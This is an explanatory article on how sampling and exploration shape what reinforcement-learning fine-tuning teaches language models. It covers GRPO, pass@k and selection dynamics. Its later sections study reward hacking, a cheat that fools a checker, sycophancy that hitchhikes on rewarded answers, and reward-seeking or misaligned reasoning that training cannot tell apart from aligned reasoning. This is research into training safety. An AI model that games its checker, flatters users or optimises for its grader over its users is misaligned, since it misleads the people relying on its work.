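# Exploration in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models: how sampling decides what is learned

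## How reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own samples

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of a large language model follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, and usually also a round of training to imitate example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each of many prompts several times, and a program or a second model scores the answers. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI applied the method at scale in 2022 to fit its InstructGPT models to human preferences. Since early 2025, developers have also used it heavily for mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check.

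In this kind of training, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. A good solution that never appears among the samples earns no reward, so it isn't reinforced. A bad habit that appears often can grow stronger if it scores well or merely accompanies answers that do. *Exploration* is the process by which a learner comes to try one behaviour and not another. The central question about exploration in language models is how far it determines what they learn, given that only behaviours the model samples can be rewarded.

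### From tokens to answers

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network computes a number $z_v$, the logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. For Meta's Llama 3 that means about 128,000 numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

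Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written, and $\tau$ for the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability spreads across tokens. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is about 7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1, about 55 times at 0.5, and about 2.7 times at 2.

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Models that write this way are called *autoregressive* because each token depends on all the earlier ones. In their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness lies in the draws. One different word in the second line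 of a calculation can lead to a different method and result, so a model that answers the same question eight times may be right only twice.

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning the probability distribution over answers that it defines for each prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy, including any reasoning and tool use. A policy's chance of producing a correct rollout varies widely from problem to problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed three short Python exercises that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

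### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the settings of one such run, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step starts with 32 questions. The model writes a *group* of 16 rollouts for each question at temperature 1, and a rule-based checker scores all 512 rollouts. For a mathematical problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one; for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. Rollouts that keep their reasoning inside designated tags receive a second reward of equal weight. The algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how far each rollout's score is above or below its group's average. It then changes the model's weights slightly, making the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. The updated model then answers the next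 questions.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy with a single answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had skipped the usual imitation stage, so this gain did not come from fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current model, and *off-policy* otherwise. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them into 16 batches with one weight update each, so the later batches came from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mostly apply these methods a little off-policy.

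### The policy gradient

The change to the weights follows a formula known as the policy gradient. Write $R(y)$ for the reward of an answer $y$. The reward that the model earns on average for prompt $x$ is a sum over every possible answer:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

To increase $J$, the optimiser needs its gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which $J$ climbs fastest. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

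$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The sum in the middle has a term for every text the model might write, so no computer could add it up. The expression on the right is an average over the model's own samples, and a few hundred rollouts give a usable estimate of it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes a given rollout more probable, and the reward determines how far to move along it.

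This formula shows that learning depends on sampling. The sum weights each answer by its probability, and an actual batch includes only the answers the model drew. A perfect proof with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled is missing from nearly every batch of 512, and when it is missing, the reward it would have earned does not affect the update.

The probability of an answer that is never sampled can still change, because all answers share the same weights. An update that raises the probability of one rollout also shifts the probabilities of similar ones. A solution that the model was very unlikely to sample at step 1 may therefore appear at step 1,000, because training has strengthened the parts it is built from. But this can only happen through updates on rollouts that the model did sample and the reward favoured.

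The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in this basic form of training, the single score at the end applies equally to every token. A mistake that the model later corrected gets the same weight in the update as the step that solved the problem.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula raises the probability of correct answers, while wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient. Estimates from a few samples are also noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the answer, such as the average reward for the prompt. This reduces the noise. It does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = 0$. The difference $R(y) - b$ is the simplest form of the advantage.

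### Advantages within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the total upward push on the two correct answers equals the total downward push on the six wrong ones. Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as some systems do, leaves the advantages unchanged because the mean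 and standard deviation change with the rewards.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of the positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total push is largest when half the answers are correct. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds the largest gradient at the same point for a simplified version of the GRPO objective. The only correct or only incorrect rollout in a group carries the most individual weight, which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats as disproportionate. Some developers drop the division by the standard deviation, which reduces this weight. Lambert warns that this has a drawback on hard problems, where the one sample that found the answer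 may be the most valuable in the batch. The benefit of the extra weight depends largely on whether the lone success was a sound solution or a lucky guess, and a score for the final answer cannot distinguish the two.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, as at the two ends of the table, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the group produces no reward-driven change to the weights. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns only from prompts on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this property as a natural curriculum.

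These empty groups are common. On the hardest exercise that Chen and colleagues printed, the model's success rate was 0.005, so a group of 16 has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer. On the easiest, the success rate was 0.9, and all 16 answers are correct in 19% of groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems with no correct rollout. A weaker model fails on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so this correlation does not isolate the harm done by the missing signal.

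Better evidence comes from *DAPO* (2025), in which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University kept sampling until every group in a batch held both right and wrong answers. This was the last of five changes they added in turn to a plain GRPO run, and it raised the AIME score from 42 to 50. Many teams also filter their problems in advance. According to Lambert, they often keep those the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Such filters save computation but discard the problems the model cannot yet solve at all.

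Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the older standard algorithm. It gets its baseline from an additional network, the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward the unfinished answer will earn. Each token therefore has its own advantage, whereas GRPO with a single final score gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. PPO needs more memory and computation than GRPO because the value model is typically about as large as the policy and has to train alongside it.

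Both algorithms limit the size of each change by *clipping*. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount (often 20%) from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value model now dominate practice.

### Fixed examples and live samples

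Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage that often comes before reinforcement learning, uses a fixed dataset of prompts with good answers from people or another model. The optimiser raises the log-probability of each token in those answers. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both methods as a sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ terms, each multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO it depends on the advantage, which can be negative, and the answers come from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore raise the probability of an answer that the model would never have written, while reinforcement learning can lower the probability of the mistakes this particular model makes, which no fixed set of good answers contains.

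DeepSeek also tested how much fresh samples matter. It fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the model's own correct answers. In one version, all the answers came from the starting model, and in the other, they came from the model as it changed. The two versions scored about the same early in training, when their samples hardly differed, but the version with fresh samples later scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. GRPO, which also penalises bad answers and reinforces good ones to different degrees, scored higher still.

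### Where the scores come from

When no program can check the answer, as in giving advice or writing a story, developers train a *reward model* to score outputs in place of a human judge. They collect pairs of answers, each labelled with which answer is better, and fit the reward model so that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred.

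A *verifiable reward* comes instead from a check such as a known answer or a set of software tests. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because its researchers had seen learned reward models lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets high scores in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For the full DeepSeek-R1, they added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage, since longer training with them risked reward hacking.

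### Measuring drift, spread and reach

A common restraint on the policy is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. The objective becomes

$$J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

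The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours texts to which the reference model gives little probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and only 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Where the penalty remains, it pulls the policy back towards the reference even when every sample in a group has the same score.

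*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's choices are. At one position in the text it is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and developers usually report the average over many tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. In a run that suffers entropy collapse this average falls fast, and the rollouts in a group become nearly identical.

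Neither quantity shows whether the model can solve a problem at all. For that, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so the Python exercise with a success rate of 0.005 has a pass@100 of about 39%. In practice $p$ is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

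$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 8 and $k = 4$, it is 15/70, so pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. Putting the measured rate of 0.25 into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 0.68. This shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average.

Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best sampling temperature rises with the number of samples, $k$, because varied samples help more when only one has to be correct. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample (pass@1) and 0.8 with 100 (pass@100).

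A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the model can produce many correct solutions but rarely does, and these are the solutions that reinforcement learning can make more likely. In *DeepSeekMath*, training with GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote among many answers but did not improve pass@k. DeepSeek's researchers inferred that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach, without improving its fundamental abilities. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions it had already seen in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers thought that reusing those questions and sampling with a simple method might explain why pass@k did not improve.

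## Which sampled behaviours come to dominate

Most models can answer a prompt in more than one way, and reinforcement learning changes how often they use each one. Which behaviour grows depends largely on how often the model already produces it and how far above average it scores. With only two or three behaviours, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Probability times advantage

Sort all possible answers into a few kinds, such as honest solutions, cheats and failures, and suppose that the policy produces kind $i$ with probability

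$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

This is the softmax function again, applied to whole behaviours instead of tokens, with one adjustable logit $\theta_i$ for each behaviour. If kind $i$ earns reward $r_i$ on average, the policy's mean reward is $\bar r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. The effect on the mean reward is therefore

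$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The training update pushes on each behaviour in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so a behaviour with twice the advantage of another but a tenth of its probability gets only a fifth of the push.

The AI safety research group Geodesic used this formula in a toy model of how a run depends on its starting point. Suppose that behaviours $a$ and $b$ earn the same reward and a third behaviour earns less. Then $a$ and $b$ share the same advantage $A$, and the ratio between them changes according to

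$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = \pi_a A - \pi_b A = (\pi_a - \pi_b)\,A$$

As long as the policy sometimes picks the worse option, $A$ is positive. So if $a$ starts out more likely than $b$, its lead keeps growing, but more slowly as failures become rare and $A$ shrinks. With starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the pushes on $a$ and $b$ are 0.14 and 0.07. This pattern is called *rich-get-richer dynamics*. Geodesic credits the first proof to a 2026 paper by Barzdukas and colleagues and adds a more elementary proof.

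The effect comes from the factor $\pi_i$, which is in the formula because a common behaviour appears in more rollouts and so contributes more to the update. If each logit moved by its advantage alone, $a$ and $b$ would keep their original ratio.

Ties like this are common in practice because a reward usually depends on only a small part of the answer. A checker that compares final answers gives the same score whether the solution uses algebra or trial values, and whether the explanation is curt or friendly. The starting model's tendencies can then determine which version comes to dominate.

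### Honest work against a cheat

Geodesic also considered a case with unequal rewards. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, so they earn 0.8 on average, while a cheat that fools the checker always earns 1. How strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each behaviour depends heavily on how common each one is.

| Honest work | Cheat | Failure | Mean reward | Push on honest work | Push on the cheat |
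|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.180 | +0.062 | +0.082 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.162 | +0.121 | +0.008 |
| 0.985 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.798 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.802 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

The cheat earns more reward than honest work, so it gets the larger push from the beginning when the two start out equally likely. But when the cheat starts at a probability of 1% and honest work at 19%, honest work gets more than 14 times the push. At a mean reward of 0.162, honest work gets the larger push once it is about 1.3 times as likely as the cheat.

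As training succeeds, honest work replaces failure, the mean reward rises towards 0.8, and the advantage of honest work falls to almost nothing. The cheat still scores about 0.2 above the mean. When failures have dropped to half the cheat's probability, the pushes towards honest work and the cheat are equal. Once failures are gone, honest work scores slightly below average and loses probability to the cheat. Geodesic notes that in this model the exact gradient always leads to the highest-reward behaviour eventually.

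The cheat can take a long time to dominate, though. With no failures left, its log-odds grow at a rate of $0.4\,\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the cheat's probability. The cheat then takes roughly 60 times as long to climb from 1% to 50% as honest work took to climb from 19% to 50%. A cheat that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long as one that starts at 1%. A low starting probability therefore delays the cheat but doesn't rule it out, and a run that stops early may end with a policy that works honestly almost all the time.

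The toy model fixes the success rate of honest work at 80%, but real training also improves the model's skill. If honest work came to succeed every time, it would earn the same reward as the cheat, and the more common behaviour would come to dominate. The outcome of a real run depends partly on whether the model gets better at the tasks before it samples the cheat often enough to learn it. Tasks that no honest attempt can solve, for instance because the tests contain an error, would preserve the cheat's advantage indefinitely.

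### Why identical runs end differently

These calculations use exact probabilities, but a training run uses only samples. In the sampled version of the toy model, the push on a behaviour is its share of the group multiplied by the difference between its reward and the group's average reward.

In the table's second row, the cheat starts with a probability of 1%, so a group of eight rollouts has only a 7.7% chance of containing a cheat. If the group contains none, the cheat's logit does not change. If it contains one cheat and seven failures, the push on the logit is $\frac{1}{8} \times (1 - \frac{1}{8}) = 0.109$, about 13 times its average of 0.008. The cheat is then more likely to appear in the next group, where it can receive another push. These accidents would average out over many groups sampled from a fixed policy, but during training the policy changes after each batch, so an early accident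 affects everything that follows.

Geodesic simulated twenty runs from the same starting point, where two behaviours were equally likely and equally rewarded. With large batches and a low learning rate, the runs stayed fairly close together. With small batches and a high learning rate, they spread out, some ending near one behaviour and some near the other. In the simulations of honest work and cheating, Geodesic found starting points from which following the exact gradient led to honest work within the allotted steps, while some sampled runs found the cheat early and learned it.

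Two runs with the same starting model, tasks and settings can thus end with different habits because their random draws differed, so a developer who trains once sees only one of the possible outcomes. Geodesic suggests checking the early steps of training and continuing only the runs that have started well. It describes how much the outcomes vary for full-sized language models as an open question.

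A behaviour that is never sampled also becomes less likely, however good it would have been, because its logit stays the same while the logits of rewarded behaviours rise. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) documents this in 18 language models. The models bet on one of two actions, a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but the underlying rule can change, and switching to the hammer is then the better choice. Where the models sampled the switch often enough, reinforcement learning closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. When the rule changed often, for example, the share of the bet on the hammer after a single failure of the key rose from 67% to 84%. But where the models hardly ever switched, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, and the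 result was worse than without training.

### Traits that travel with success

Training also changes properties of the answers that the reward does not measure, such as their length, their tone or how often they agree with the user. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula that applies to any such trait.

Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly answer $y$ shows the trait, and let $T_t$ be the average of $s$ over the policy's answers at step $t$. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$. The new average is

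$$T_{t+1} = \sum_y \pi_{t+1}(y)\,s(y) = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\omega(y)\,s(y) = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega s]$$

The new probabilities add up to 1, so $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega] = 1$, and the change in the trait is

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \text{Cov}_t(\omega, s)$$

A trait becomes more common when the update raises, on average, the probability of answers that show it. The derivation does not require the trait to have caused the higher score.

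George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Its general form has a second term, $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega\,\Delta s]$, for changes in the individuals themselves between generations. This term is zero for a property of the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because the same text can produce different activity after an update.

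Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones contain a bulleted list. Lists then appear in 50% of all answers. An update makes every correct answer 10% more probable and every wrong answer 10% less probable. Lists now appear in $0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 51\%$ of answers, even though formatting does not affect the checker's verdict. If later updates also treat all correct answers alike, the share of lists rises to 60% and stops there, because every answer is then correct. For the share to rise further, updates would have to make correct answers with lists more probable relative to correct answers without them, which rich-get-richer dynamics can do.

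Soubki and colleagues call the rise or fall of an unrewarded trait *trait hitchhiking*. They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

The first test of the formula was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, small enough to compute every probability exactly. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait that no available answer shows can't change, even if it would have correlated with reward.

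Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as $(36+22) \times 6$, and each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the four options. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The researchers made the suggestion right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time during training, and added a control condition with no suggestions. They trained three models for each condition, with 100 updates per model, 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

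Each model answered 512 test questions in two versions that hinted at different wrong answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to follow the hint, was measured by how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed elsewhere. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or without hints, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. Across all conditions, the change that the Price equation attributed to selection was within 0.033 of the measured change.

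The jump between 25% and 50% makes sense in terms of reward. With four options, blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. Following one that is right half the time doubles the score of a model that can't do the sum. This also makes the experiment an imperfect case of hitchhiking, because copying the hint itself earned reward during training, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. Following wrong hints never earned reward, but it came from the same habit as following right ones, and the model had no easy way to tell right hints from wrong ones.

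In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They tracked the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into thousands of separately measurable features. They followed 15 of the 32,768 features: the five that correlated most positively with reward at the start, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it, so the features of a given text stayed fixed, and any change in their average had to come from a change in which texts the model wrote.

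Features that began with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those that began with a negative one became less active. Neutral features overall stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model kept improving at the problems after that. The Price equation's estimates for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. Soubki and colleagues concede that freezing the early layers may be impractical in real training.

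### From bookkeeping to forecasts

Such close agreement is weak evidence that training is predictable. When the trait score is fixed, the Price equation follows from the definition of an average and holds exactly, so the experiments tested how accurately a limited sample of answers can estimate its terms. Computing $\omega$ also requires the model's probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as an accounting mechanism, not as a way to forecast a run. A forecast needs an additional assumption about how $\omega$ depends on things a developer can measure beforehand.

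Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to supply one, for a model with 501 billion parameters. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts and scores $g$ standard deviations higher than the alternatives within the same group. GRPO's advantages average zero, so rollouts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of $g(1-\pi)$ and the others have $-g\pi$. As in Geodesic's model, each side's logit moves by its probability times its advantage. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour then change at the rate

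$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \kappa\eta\,\big[\pi \cdot g(1-\pi) + (1-\pi) \cdot g\pi\big] = 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. The cheat in the table obeys the same law once failures are gone, with 0.2 as the reward gap. Growth is fastest when the behaviour appears in half the rollouts, and 25 times slower when it appears in 1% of them. A behaviour with $g$ near zero stays at its starting level.

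This last point is consistent with the rich-get-richer result, in which the probabilities of equally rewarded behaviours diverge, because the two calculations make different comparisons. Geodesic's behaviours $a$ and $b$ earn the same reward as each other but more than a third option, so each has a positive $g$ when measured against everything else. A tone of voice that appears equally often in successes and failures does not have a positive $g$.

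Reflection AI measures $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning begins, and fits $\kappa\eta$ once, on a single completed run. A companion equation predicts that the reward itself rises in proportion to the spread of scores within groups. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79, which corresponds to about 62% of the variation between cases. The correlation was only 0.46, or about 21% of the variation, for predictions based on the pass@k ceiling alone, which is the best score the model could reach by choosing among many samples.

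Reflection AI reports that the equation correctly predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress unwanted behaviours. Its engineers used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and template-like answers. This is the strongest evidence so far that the probability-times-advantage rule carries over to large models, though it comes from the developer's own runs and recipe. The 0.79 figure also applies to gains in reward, which training optimises directly. The claim about side effects is more modest and mostly concerns whether they increase or decrease.

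### Explaining why a trait spreads

A forecast of this kind can be right without identifying the cause. A model might agree with users more after training because agreement earned reward, because agreeable answers happened to be correct, or because a habit learned on one kind of task carried over to another, and these causes call for different remedies. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward, which would discourage agreement in all three cases but would not fix a faulty grader or a skewed set of tasks.

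*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures behind a change in a trait. It also reports tests of the framework across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. The Price equation gives the total effect of selection on a trait. Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to identify which pressures produce that effect, so that developers can intervene on the pressure responsible.

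A more speculative line of work applies the idea of selection to the reasoning and motives behind an answer. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the network that mediate between the input and the choice of words, without claiming that models feel desires. Under the *behavioral selection model*, training favours a motivation to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the motivation reinforced, and its initial probability also affects how common it becomes. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which a prior probability combines with evidence.

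The reward may be unable to distinguish between two motivations. Geodesic illustrates this with a simulation in which aligned and misaligned reasoning produce the same results on the training tasks but different results elsewhere. Three runs began with different mixtures of the two. Their training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with more aligned reasoning behaved well on the other tasks. Geodesic reports that Barzdukas and colleagues obtained a similar result with real language models that they had first fine-tuned on mixed transcripts. It adds that these test cases were artificial and that more natural examples are still missing.

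Much of this literature is concerned with *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well rather than what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places it in a wider family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. A model may rarely reason this way at the start, which by the earlier arithmetic should put the pattern at a disadvantage. *Physics of RL*, an essay with its own toy model, argues that reward-seeking also has an advantage, because thinking about the reward can help with every kind of task, while a narrower habit gains only from the kind it helps with. In the toy model, more varied training tasks can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is roughly a straight line when task variety and starting probability are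 both plotted on logarithmic scales. A reader's comment on the essay points out that this depends on whether learning on one task transfers to others, and adds that a motivation may also win because its results improve faster with practice, even if they are poor at first.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned checkpoints from successive stages of reinforcement learning on invented documents that described what the model's grader likes and what another authority, such as the user or the law, likes. They then measured whose preferences each checkpoint followed, and reported a shift over training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find this shift. It was a course project on one model family, so it casts doubt on how general the effect is but does not refute the original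 finding.

### Where toy models stop

The hand calculations above give each behaviour its own logit, so they can't show how training on one task changes behaviour on another. In a language model, all answers share the same weights, and an update can carry a habit into tasks where nobody rewarded it. Reflection AI saw this when it trained Beam on tasks that required asking a simulated customer for missing information. The model also began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, and the company had to add penalties there to stop it.

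The toy models also tend to have a single task and to end up with a single dominant behaviour. A model trained on varied problems can keep several strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning led a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems. A behaviour's average frequency over a whole training set can obscure such differences, since the behaviour may be dominant on one type of prompt and very rare on another.

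Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a behaviour, so the table omits any cheat that nobody thought of, and its $\pi$ and $g$ are never measured. The measurement can also miss a known behaviour that is rare. If the behaviour's rate is one in 10,000, a few dozen groups of eight rollouts will probably contain no example, but a run with millions of rollouts will sample it hundreds of times.

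Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way. It proposes a direct test in which researchers fine-tune several copies of a model to show a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs goblins, each in a different fraction of its answers. They would then train all the copies on the same rewarded task and measure how common the quirk is at the end. If the rich-get-richer result holds, quirks that start out common should displace equally rewarded alternatives, and the quirk's frequency should differ more between copies after training than before.

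## Checking what the starting model can already produce

Before a training run, a developer can measure how often the starting model produces a behaviour. They take some of the training prompts, sample many answers to each, and count how many show the behaviour. The same answers can be used to measure both wanted behaviours, such as correct proofs, and unwanted ones, such as proofs that merely assert the result.

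The temperature, length limit and prompt template should match those of the planned run, since all three affect the counts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models did much worse at mathematics when the prompt used the official chat template. Training with that template can then show a large gain just by recovering what the model could already do without it.

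### How often a group contains a success

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each rollout, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, which is pass@k with $k = G$.

| Success rate $p$ | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6% |

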